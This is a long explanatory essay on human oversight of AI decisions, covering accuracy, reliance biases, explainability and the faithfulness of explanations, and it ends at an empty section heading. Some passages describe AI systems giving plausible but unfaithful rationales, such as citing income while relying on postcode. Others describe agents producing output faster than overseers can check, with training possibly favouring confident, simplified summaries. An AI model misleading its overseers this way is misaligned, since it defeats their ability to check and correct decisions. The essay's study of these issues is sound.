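# Whether human-in-the-loop AI can be both accurate and explainable

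## What a human in the loop does, and what accurate and explainable mean

In human-in-the-loop AI, a person must accept, change or reject an AI system's output before it takes effect. In the most common version, the AI recommends a diagnosis, a loan decision or a risk category, and a doctor, bank employee or judge makes the final decision. The person is there to catch the AI's errors and to explain the decision to the patient, applicant or defendant.

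In breast screening, for example, a radiologist opens a set of mammograms (breast X-rays) in software from Vara, a Berlin company. If the software is very confident that the images are normal, it fills in the report before she starts, according to Grand Challenge's *Vara*, a product listing that relies on the company's own information. She looks at the images and either signs the report or changes it. After she decides, the software flags the exam if she has put it in a low-suspicion category and the software is very confident that she has missed something.

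In September 2026 Vara obtained European certification for a version of its software that may close exams it classes as clearly normal without a radiologist, while at least one radiologist still reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. This is attractive because European programmes read every mammogram twice, the radiologist workforce is shrinking, and about 97% of the images turn out normal, by company figures reported in The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

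So what the radiologist adds to the exams she still reads has become a practical question. If she signs whatever the software has filled in, the programme pays for her time but gets no check on the software's work. If she overrules the software, she may be fixing an error or making one. If she can't tell why the software rated an exam as it did, she may have little to tell a patient who asks.

### Approving, monitoring, or neither

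People sometimes use "human in the loop" for anyone connected with an automated system. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify cases by what happens if the person does nothing. She is in the loop if no decision can be made without her, as when software prepares a payment and waits for her approval. She is "on the loop" if the decision goes through unless she intervenes, as when software sends the payment after a minute unless somebody cancels it. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between these two designs, although a well-known scale of automation places them at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, as if the second merely had a little more automation. Their argument seems right, because her inattention stops the payment in the first design but lets it through in the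 second.

In the remaining case, no person can affect the decision before it takes effect. Vara's autonomous mode works this way for the woman whose exam the software closes. People may still set the software's limits in advance or review its logs afterwards, and Baum and Laux count both as being on the loop. But these activities can only change how the system treats later cases.

A human's role can differ between decisions made by the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change (she is in the loop), chooses its own route unless she overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency faster than she could react.

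Somebody who clicks "approve" on every case without looking is in the loop by definition, since nothing happens without the click, but she oversees nothing. A well-prepared person who monitors the system and can intervene may protect people better. This is why the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight, not just a person's presence. Meaningful oversight needs a person who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them.

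In machine learning, "human in the loop" often means an annotator who labels training examples. Her labels shape the model, but she doesn't decide anybody's case, so her role differs from the one at issue here. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the term to three sources: aviation, where the operator must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise consequential actions; and machine learning, where human feedback trains the model. They add that the user of an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with some autonomy) now tends to have all three roles at once.

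### The AI's accuracy and final accuracy

A model's accuracy is the proportion of examples for which it gives a correct output, according to *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). This figure can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If 97% of mammograms are normal, a program that labels them all normal is 97% accurate but never detects a cancer. Medical studies therefore usually also report sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that the system detects) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that it identifies as healthy).

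Where a person decides last, there is another accuracy to measure. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give each element its own letter. X is the truth, for instance whether the patient has the disease. H is the judgement the person would reach alone, A is the AI's output, and F is the final decision. The AI's accuracy is then Pr(A = X), the probability that its output matches the truth, and final accuracy is Pr(F = X). For a yes-or-no decision it follows from these definitions that

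Pr(F = X) = Pr(A = X) + Pr(A wrong, F right) − Pr(A right, F wrong).

Final accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases where the person corrects an AI error, minus the share where she changes a correct output to a wrong one. Both kinds of change are overrides, meaning final decisions that differ from the AI's recommendation.

In a hypothetical example, an AI reads 1,000 chest X-rays for pneumonia and gets 900 right, while a radiologist working alone would get 850 right. When she reviews the AI's readings, she corrects 30 of its 100 errors but also overturns 20 of its correct readings, so 910 of the final decisions are right. If she corrects the same 30 errors but overturns 50 correct readings, 880 are right. If she accepts every reading, 900 are right, the same as for the AI alone.

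Researchers judge these results by two standards. Augmentation means that the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. All three outcomes pass, since 880, 900 and 910 all exceed 850. Even a radiologist who approves everything counts as "augmented", although she contributes nothing. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that the two together do better than either one alone, and only 910 passes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) notes that many studies measure augmentation, while most people who talk about the potential of such systems have complementarity in mind, since without it one could use whichever of the two is better.

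The final decision usually differs from the AI's only if the person initially disagreed with it. When that holds, complementarity requires some cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong. Campagner and colleagues call these "broken leg" cases, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg.

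### Reliance and the biases that distort it

Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Both are behaviors, while trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust from reliance because someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. It defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. By that definition, a person who approves everything is not relying on the AI appropriately, even if the AI is nearly always right.

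A yes-or-no decision has eight possible combinations of right and wrong. The table follows the scheme of Campagner and colleagues, with the last column reworded to use the terms above.

| Person's own judgement | AI output | Final decision | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | Correct advice accepted |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Override that avoids an error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance: the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one |
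| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance, against the person's own first view |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct advice accepted: the AI repaired the person's error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance: the person stuck to a mistake |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Override, although both began wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance, though the advice may have changed nothing |

The third row and the last look the same in a record that contains only the AI's output and the final decision. In both, the person accepted a wrong answer, but only in the third did the AI mislead her. Telling them apart requires knowing what she would have decided alone, and in some work there may be no such judgement. Baum and Laux give the example of a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display that marks tissue boundaries and risk zones. She could not have formed the same judgement without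 the display, so it is hard to say in what sense she checks it.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. It causes errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the software marks a harmless spot on a mammogram, and a radiologist who would otherwise have dismissed it calls the patient back for tests. It also causes errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it, such as a tumour that the radiologist would have found without the software. Errors of omission are harder for others to notice because there is no bad recommendation on record to question. A closely related term, automation complacency, refers to lax monitoring of a system that the operator believes is reliable.

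Anchoring is a more general bias in which people who see a figure or an answer before making up their own minds tend to end up close to it. A doctor who would have put a patient's risk at 30% may settle on 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 70%. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same effect in AI oversight, where people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Vara's software shows the radiologist its pre-filled report before she has judged the exam, and the warning about a possible miss afterwards. Other products also put the AI's version first, such as Aidoc's First Read, which generates preliminary report text for chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers the US regulator's decision to give First Read that designation.

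The ICO warns that people can also rely too little on a system because they don't trust it, which it calls "automation-distrust bias". Much of the research literature calls a similar reluctance algorithm aversion. Campagner and colleagues add self-anchoring, in which a person keeps her own first answer when the AI has the right one.

### Four things that somebody may want explained

"Explainable" is vaguer than "accurate" because several different things may need explaining. A lender's model might award 20 points for at least two years in the same job, 15 for a year without missed payments and 10 for debts below a third of income. It recommends a loan at 30 points or more. An applicant has been in her job for three years, missed a payment in the spring and owes half her income. She gets 20 points, so the model recommends refusal.

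The list of points explains how the model works, since it sets out the whole scoring rule. The model gave this output because the applicant scored 20 and needed 30. The reason for the final decision depends on the loan officer, who may have agreed with the model, or may have approved the loan because the missed payment was the bank's own mistake. Who is responsible for the decision depends on the organisation, and the explanation should tell the applicant whom to contact if she wants a review.

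The ICO's guidance covers all of these. It separates "rationale" explanations from "responsibility" explanations, and explanations of the result in a particular case from explanations of the process behind the system. Under the guidance, where a person has had meaningful involvement, the organisation must also explain how and why that person reached their judgement with the AI's help. This requirement is easy to overlook because most technical work on explainable AI deals with the model and its outputs, and even a perfect account of those leaves out the person's reasons.

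How useful an explanation is also depends on who reads it. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) observe that a detailed explanation may describe a system correctly but be of little use to a lay reader, while a short one may be clear but leave out a lot. For example, an auditor and a refused applicant would probably want different explanations.

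### Interpretable models, post hoc explanations and faithfulness

The lender's points score is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Phillips and colleagues call such models "self-interpretable" because the model is itself the explanation. Anyone with the list can work out the result for any applicant and see what would change it. Small decision trees and simple regression formulas are also interpretable models.

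Many image-reading systems and all large language models are too complex to read in this way. For these, developers use post hoc explanations, which are accounts of an opaque model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. A common type is a heat map laid over an X-ray. One way to make it is to cover each small patch of the image in turn, run the model again and record how far its score for pneumonia falls. The patches that lower the score most when covered appear in red. This method requires only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs, not knowledge of its internal workings. The map shows the radiologist where these patches are, but not what the model detected there or why that should count as pneumonia.

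Another type is the counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For the applicant above, a true one is "You would have got the loan if your debts had been below a third of your income", because the extra 10 points would have brought her score to 30. This is useful to her, but it explains almost nothing about the rest of the score.

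An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the output or decision. Phillips and colleagues call much the same property "explanation accuracy" and distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is correct. An output can be correct while its explanation is unfaithful, as when a model finds a real pneumonia but the heat map highlights the wrong part of the lung. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong output, and this can help a reviewer because it may show her where the model went wrong.

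Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Suppose a lender replaces its points score with a language model, and the model recommends refusal with the written rationale, "The applicant's income is too irregular." The loan officer finds this sensible. If the recommendation actually depended on the applicant's postcode, the rationale is plausible but unfaithful, and it has distracted the officer from the factor she should have questioned. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) points out that training systems to write explanations from example explanation texts favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. It gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and believes the reasons that come with it, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case there.

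Reading an explanation is not enough to tell whether it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers have to use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A person's explanation may be unfaithful too. If a loan officer follows the model's recommendation and then writes up her own reasons, those may not be the reasons she followed it.

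## Three answers to the question

Researchers disagree about whether having a person review an AI's output makes decisions more accurate, easier to explain, both or neither. One camp thinks the reviewer mostly adds errors when the AI is more accurate, and that proven accuracy matters more than explanation. Another thinks the reviewer adds context and catches errors, provided they can understand what the AI is doing. A third thinks oversight, as organisations run it in practice, provides neither accuracy nor explanations and mainly protects whoever chose the system.

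### Proven accuracy comes first

This position is older than modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl, the psychologist who came up with the broken-leg example, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical (or "mechanical") prediction, a fixed formula turns the facts into a forecast, for instance by adding up points. In the roughly 20 comparisons Meehl had, the formulas usually did at least as well as the experts.

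In one of these comparisons, psychiatric staff and a formula both predicted how patients would respond to shock therapy. The staff later judged the results at a meeting, which probably favored their own predictions, but the formula still did much better. Some of the formula's inputs were rough impressions of the kind psychiatrists form every day, so the experts' observations were useful, but the formula was better at combining them. Later research in other fields found much the same pattern.

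*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. It substantially outperformed them in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and did about equally well in most of the others. Meehl wrote in a later preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that at most 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician. Another meta-analysis, of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found a 13% gain from statistical methods in its most stringent sample. In the few head-to-head tests on medical diagnosis, however, simple prediction rules have rarely beaten doctors, and the differences probably reflect different thresholds for calling a case positive.

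These studies compare an expert with a formula. They don't show what happens when the expert sees the formula's answer and can change it, so the argument needs a further premise about overrides. In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer improves on the AI's accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, it must be wrong more than five times as often in the cases she overrides as it is overall. If it is right 98% of the time, it must be wrong more than 25 times as often in those cases. Her task therefore gets harder as the AI improves, unless she has information that the AI lacks.

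Knowing that someone has a broken leg is exactly this kind of knowledge, and Meehl accepted that an observer who has it should ignore the formula. His followers add that experts think they have found such exceptions far too often. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts would sometimes do better to defer to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve." This camp can also cite *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

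The best-known argument that explanations are unimportant comes from Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote about black-box systems in medicine in 2019. London says people expect experts to explain their decisions so that others can check them. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because engineers understand most of the relevant causes. London argues that much of medicine lacks this understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use these drugs because they had evidence that the drugs helped.

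Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because, in theory, removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London adds that when a doctor adjusts a treatment to a patient's age or other illnesses, she often relies on associations that nobody else can inspect. A rule that AI must be explainable would then hold it to a standard that doctors don't meet. If a hospital followed the rule by choosing a simpler model that missed more disease, patients would suffer. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", unless there is some assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

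One objection is that people can spot dangerous patterns in a model they can read. London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed a bed might have sent them home. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and adjust. London replies that the ratings were correct as predictions of who would die under existing practice, and that the mistake would be using them to answer a different question. He would use each system only for tasks on which it has been tested against standard care, and keep checking its performance. This is a good reply, but it depends on people noticing that the question has changed, which is easier with a model they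 can read.

London's argument is about which model to choose, and he doesn't propose removing the doctor. Some in this camp also mean more than a high test score by "accuracy". Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, discusses the philosophers Durán and Jongsma, who expect a reliable system to make sense in light of expert knowledge, besides scoring well. A program meant to detect criminality from photographs of faces would fail their standard however well it scored. Buijsman also discusses Krishnan, who argues that people can find discrimination by comparing a system's outcomes across groups, without explaining how the system works.

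### Explanation makes oversight work

Supporters of human review expect many decisions to involve facts that a points score leaves out. A loan officer might approve an application, for example, because she knows that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake. Supporters also think that she needs an explanation to use this knowledge well. If she can see that the applicant lost 15 points for the missed payment, she knows what to correct, whereas if she sees only "refuse", she can't tell whether the mistake affected the result. Some philosophers go further and argue that questioning the human reviewer can make a black-box system explainable.

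This is also the majority opinion among people who advise organisations on AI. For *AI Explainability*, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 30 experts in 2025 whether they agreed that "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Linda Leopold of the clothing company H&M Group said that effective oversight relies on explainability. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that a reviewer who can't see how a system reached its conclusions becomes a rubber stamp. Among those less sure, Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo called AI explainability "a fallacy", and Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute said that strong oversight and expertise must take the place of explanation where it isn't possible.

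The poll shows what these experts believe, but it is weak evidence that they are right. The statement also assumed that the oversight was effective, which the other two camps doubt.

Buijsman, a philosopher at TU Delft in the Netherlands, gives a fuller argument. He accepts, for the sake of argument, his opponents' standard that a procedure is justified if it leads to the right outcome often enough. He points out that in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate model leads to the right outcomes only if that person relies on it appropriately.

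People often fail to benefit from an accurate system's advice. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues that Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the output of a system with 86% accuracy, and could then change their answers. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, and the advice did not improve their results. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters who evaluated 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. A buyer who compares only the systems' own accuracy may therefore choose the one that leads to worse decisions.

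Buijsman's next premise is that explanations would help reviewers. A good explanation makes an output easier to check, so a reviewer is less likely to dismiss the output out of caution or accept it out of laziness. He admits that the evidence is limited. Most studies of common explanation methods, such as scores for the importance of each input, find little or no improvement in people's decisions. But participants in these studies also get no better at predicting what the system will do, so Buijsman infers that the methods haven't given them any real understanding. He puts more weight on a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make a particular task easier to check and over-reliance fell.

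His inference is plausible, but if the failures don't count because the explanations weren't good enough, then most existing research can't count against the claim that good explanations would work. For now, that claim rests on a handful of studies and on the observation that people already ask each other for reasons when a lot is at stake.

The rest of his case depends less on the reviewer. People discover some errors only after the decision, when somebody complains or an organisation investigates. An applicant may accept every fact that a lender used and still dispute the reasoning, but only if she knows what it was. Developers can also repair a system more precisely if they know why it failed, so an opaque system may start out more accurate but improve more slowly.

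Buijsman also collects arguments that don't depend on outcomes. Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to "informed self-advocacy", which requires enough information to plan around the rules that affect them and to challenge mistakes. Lazar argues that those who hold power over others through AI owe them explanations if that power is to be legitimate, even when they use it well. On these arguments, even a correctly refused applicant loses something if nobody can tell her why she was refused.

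Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, his outcome-based argument gives no reason to reject it. He proposes changing what opaque AI does instead of banning it, so that a person can explain the decision without explaining the AI. One experimental tool for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) suggests hypotheses and further tests instead of telling the doctor whether the patient has it. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results she knows how to interpret. At one insurance company, an AI automatically pays claims with high scores and sends the rest to employees, who judge them without its help, so every rejection comes from a person who can give reasons for it.

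This solves much of the problem, though perhaps not all of it. If a patient asks why nobody ran a particular test, the reason may be that the tool didn't suggest it. Buijsman notes that his sepsis example assumes doctors will stay skilled at choosing tests.

### Oversight that mainly protects the institution

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who work with automated systems tend to lose such skills. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better or more reliably than the operator, then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice, so her skills fade, but she has to step in when conditions are unusual and the job is hardest.

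Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, applies Bainbridge's reasoning to courts, police forces and welfare agencies. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect better predictions than their staff can make, and then ask the same staff to check those predictions. Green thinks evaluating a prediction is harder than making one, which seems too strong as a general rule. A radiologist may overlook a small tumour but recognise it once software has marked the spot. A judge who sees a defendant's risk score, however, has nothing comparable to look at.

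Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise that a person must keep discretion, and seven call for human input to be "meaningful". His first criticism is that people can't reliably carry out the oversight described in these policies. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding somebody who clicks "approve". Officials with real discretion tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. Explanations, which some of the policies recommend, can make people trust bad advice more. Green mentions an exception, a child-protection tool in Pennsylvania whose users overrode many of its errors. The research he relies on predates the current generation of AI systems, and much of it concerns fairly simple risk scores.

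Green's argument so far resembles Meehl's, but he departs from Meehl in his second criticism, which is that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt bad systems. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew about doubts over the tool's accuracy and fairness, but let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because judges have no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and if the scores do change sentences, the court's reassurance fails.

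In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish, who led the AI on the Ground Initiative at the research institute Data & Society, called the human operator of such a system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. An operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

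Green recounts a case that fits this description, in which Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had matched him incorrectly. The three companies that produced the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen to buy a system that was wrong so often.

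Green would therefore replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous tests. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only with evidence that it improves their decisions. Researchers would test the combination of person and algorithm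 in the laboratory, ideally with laypeople first and then with practitioners.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get city council approval before they use surveillance technology. The proposal makes it harder to blame a junior employee, because agency leaders have to defend the system under their own names before anybody uses it. But it relies on council members and citizens being able to judge technical evidence, and Green acknowledges that robust public participation remains an unsolved problem.

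Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, summing up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent that writes software or handles files may ask its user to approve one step after another, and it produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than the user can read them. Many users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the industry calls "approval fatigue". Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

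They also worry about a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simplified summaries, which later users will approve even more readily. They propose this mechanism but have not measured it. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is also thinner than the evidence for inattention. It includes users' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, a task quite different from supervising AI. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) adds a simpler concern, that agents act quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread.

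Mitchell and colleagues want to keep the human overseer but redesign the job. Among other things, the overseer would record her own view before seeing the agent's, regularly do the work without AI, and have nothing to gain from approving the agent's output. Her employer would plant known errors to check that she is still paying attention. Some people object that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives its user a document to judge, whereas an agent acts while its user tries to keep up. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that reading them takes the same attention that long use of AI wears down.

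### Where they part

Meehl's followers, Buijsman and Green all accept that people often handle AI advice badly, but they disagree about whether this can change. Buijsman expects people to rely on AI more appropriately once they understand it. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers explanations shown to let them predict what the system will do, then checking whether most of their overrides were right. If most still weren't, Buijsman's case would have to rest on appeals, repairs and people's right to reasons. Testing Bainbridge's prediction would require a longer study, because a reviewer who does well for an afternoon may not do well after two years.

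They also discuss different decisions. London writes about medicine, where a biopsy or a patient's later health can often show whether a diagnosis was right. Green writes about sentencing and welfare, where a decision may have to balance several aims and no later event proves it correct. An algorithm can be very good at predicting arrests without being good at choosing sentences. London's argument is therefore much stronger for mammograms than for prison terms, and Green's point about discretion is a weak objection to a system that only looks for tumours.

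Even people who agreed on all these facts could disagree about moral questions, such as how much accuracy to give up so that people can have reasons. London thinks first of the patient whose cancer a simpler model would have missed, while Vredenburgh thinks of people who need reasons in order to challenge a decision. Both concerns are legitimate, but their weight depends on the setting. A loan applicant has more need than a patient for reasons she can check and dispute, because a lender may not want what she wants, whereas a doctor and patient usually want the same thing.

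Another question is who should answer for mistakes. Buijsman wants somebody who can explain the decision, and a reviewer with a properly designed job might be that person. Elish and Green would look first at those who designed, sold or bought the system, because those people had more control over its failures. Green also thinks some systems would be unjust even if they made no errors and every reviewer did her job perfectly. He thinks better oversight of police facial recognition would make matters worse, because it would be harder to argue that the police shouldn't have the technology at all.

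## Does a human reviewer make decisions more or less accurate?

A human reviewer's effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right and how well the reviewer can tell when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers determine this effect: a, the share of cases in which the AI is right; r, the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides; and f, the share of its right outputs that the reviewer overrides.

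As before, final accuracy is the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which she corrects an error, minus the share in which she spoils a correct output. In these letters,

Final accuracy = a + (1 − a)r − af = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r.

She improves on the AI only if (1 − a)r > af, which is the same as

r/f > a/(1 − a).

The left side measures how well she tells the AI's errors from its correct outputs. A ratio of 5 means she is five times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. The right side is the odds that the AI is right. This is the earlier rule that more than half of her overrides must be right, rearranged to separate her skill from the AI's accuracy.

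A reviewer can make decisions less accurate even if she overrides wrong outputs more often than right ones. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and she overrides half of its wrong outputs and a tenth of its right ones. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 of the AI's 100 errors but makes 90 of its 900 correct outputs wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. She is five times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, but at this level of AI accuracy she would need to be more than nine times as likely to improve the results.

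The table shows the ratio the reviewer needs at several levels of AI accuracy. The last column shows the share of correct outputs she would have to override by mistake to cancel her gains, assuming she catches half of the AI's errors.

| AI accuracy | Ratio r/f must exceed | Break-even share of right outputs overridden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 2.3 | 21% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
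| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

When a model is 99% accurate, a reviewer of 1,000 cases has only 10 errors to find. If she corrects five of them but wrongly overrides five of the 990 correct decisions, accuracy stays at 99%.

The same test applies to any group of cases. An AI that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time for patients with a rare disease, and in that group a ratio above 1.5 is enough. A reviewer who can identify these patients and concentrates on them, leaving routine cases alone, can help even when the AI's overall accuracy is high.

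So far the test counts all errors equally. Suppose instead that missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as removing a harmless mole, and that the AI is right in 99% of the cases it calls harmless. Each melanoma the reviewer finds among those cases then justifies up to 20 needless removals, so the ratio she needs drops from 99 to about 5. If half of the moles the AI calls suspicious are melanomas, the ratio she needs for those rises from 1 to 20, because missing one melanoma does more harm than 19 needless removals. A hospital might therefore want her to add warnings but not to cancel them. She could also lower the number of correct decisions and still leave patients better off.

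### Average results across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that Meehl's followers can cite. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

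On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This is augmentation without complementarity. Malone called it the team's "most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

The effect depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where the AI was better, adding people made results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Where people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = +0.46). If people had just blended their own answers with the AI's, the combination could not have beaten the better of the two. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves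 and when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%.

Because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, a reviewer needed the same ratio, about 2.7, to improve on it. The participants fell short of this ratio for hotel reviews but easily exceeded it for birds. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, and more if they spoiled any correct answers. So an organisation can't predict from the AI's accuracy alone whether a reviewer will help.

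The results also differed significantly by type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did better (g = +0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes this gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creation tasks mix parts that people do better with routine parts that AI does at least as well, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

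The experiments varied so much that the overall figure is a poor guide to any particular hospital or bank. Most used a single measure, such as accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a less accurate human reviewer may be worth keeping if she prevents rare but very serious errors. The figure of +0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. To apply the comparison with "the better of the two", an organisation has to test both to find out which is better.

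Participants may also have had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that most gave participants few opportunities to learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. There was tentative evidence of better results in the experiments that provided these opportunities. This is only a correlation, but it is a fair reason to doubt that people's early performance with an unfamiliar system is the best they can do.

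The most obvious limit of this evidence is its age, since the experiments end in June 2023 and mostly tested older kinds of AI, not systems that generate text or images. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in the 2022–23 studies taken alone, which might have been the start of an improvement.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced this loss to −0.20.

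AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. The second result is also based on only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments didn't measure how the AI performed alone. Still, the results were in the same direction in two sets of studies with almost no overlap, and the newer set provides no evidence that generative AI has closed the gap.

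### A reviewer with no extra information

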